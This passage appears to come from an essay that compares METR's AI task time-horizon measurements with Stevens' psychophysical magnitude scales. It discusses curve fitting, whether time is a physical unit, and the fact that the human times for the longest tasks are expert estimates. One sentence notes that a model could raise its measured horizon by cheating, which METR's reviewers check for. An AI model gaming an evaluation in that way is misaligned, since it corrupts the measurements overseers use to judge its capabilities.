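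A logistic curve on log time is convenient and fits METR's data well overall, just as a power function usually fits magnitude estimates. But the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes appeared only when Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve. They warn that tasks longer than those METR has used could produce another flat stretch, or a steep one, and that checks on the logistic formula would not detect it.

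The main difference between METR's time horizons and Stevens' scales is that human time is a physical quantity. Squaring all of an observer's numbers would double Stevens' exponent without weakening his evidence, whereas squaring all of METR's horizons would halve the doubling time but the results would no longer match the times measured for people. Minutes also have a true zero, and two one-hour tasks done one after the other take two hours, which is the kind of addition Campbell asked for. This fixes the unit of the time scale, while the unit of loudness was never fixed in this way.

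The responses also differ. A model passes or fails a task's tests instead of reporting how hard the task seems, so it cannot compress or stretch its answers to suit the range. Observers in a psychophysics experiment could produce almost any exponent by choosing their numbers, but a model can raise its time horizon only by completing more tasks or by cheating, which METR's reviewers look for.

These advantages weaken at the top of the scale. For 29% of the tasks, and for most of the longest ones, the human time is an expert's estimate instead of a measurement. An expert who guesses that a task would take 30 hours is choosing a number to represent a quantity, much as Stevens' observers did when they judged how long a noise had lasted. Those judgments grew faster than clock time under some methods and more slowly under others. If experts underestimate how long the longest tasks take, the frontier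 horizon is longer than METR reports, and if they overestimate it, the horizon is shorter. METR could find out by paying people to complete a sample of the tasks whose times were estimated, although each would take a skilled professional days.
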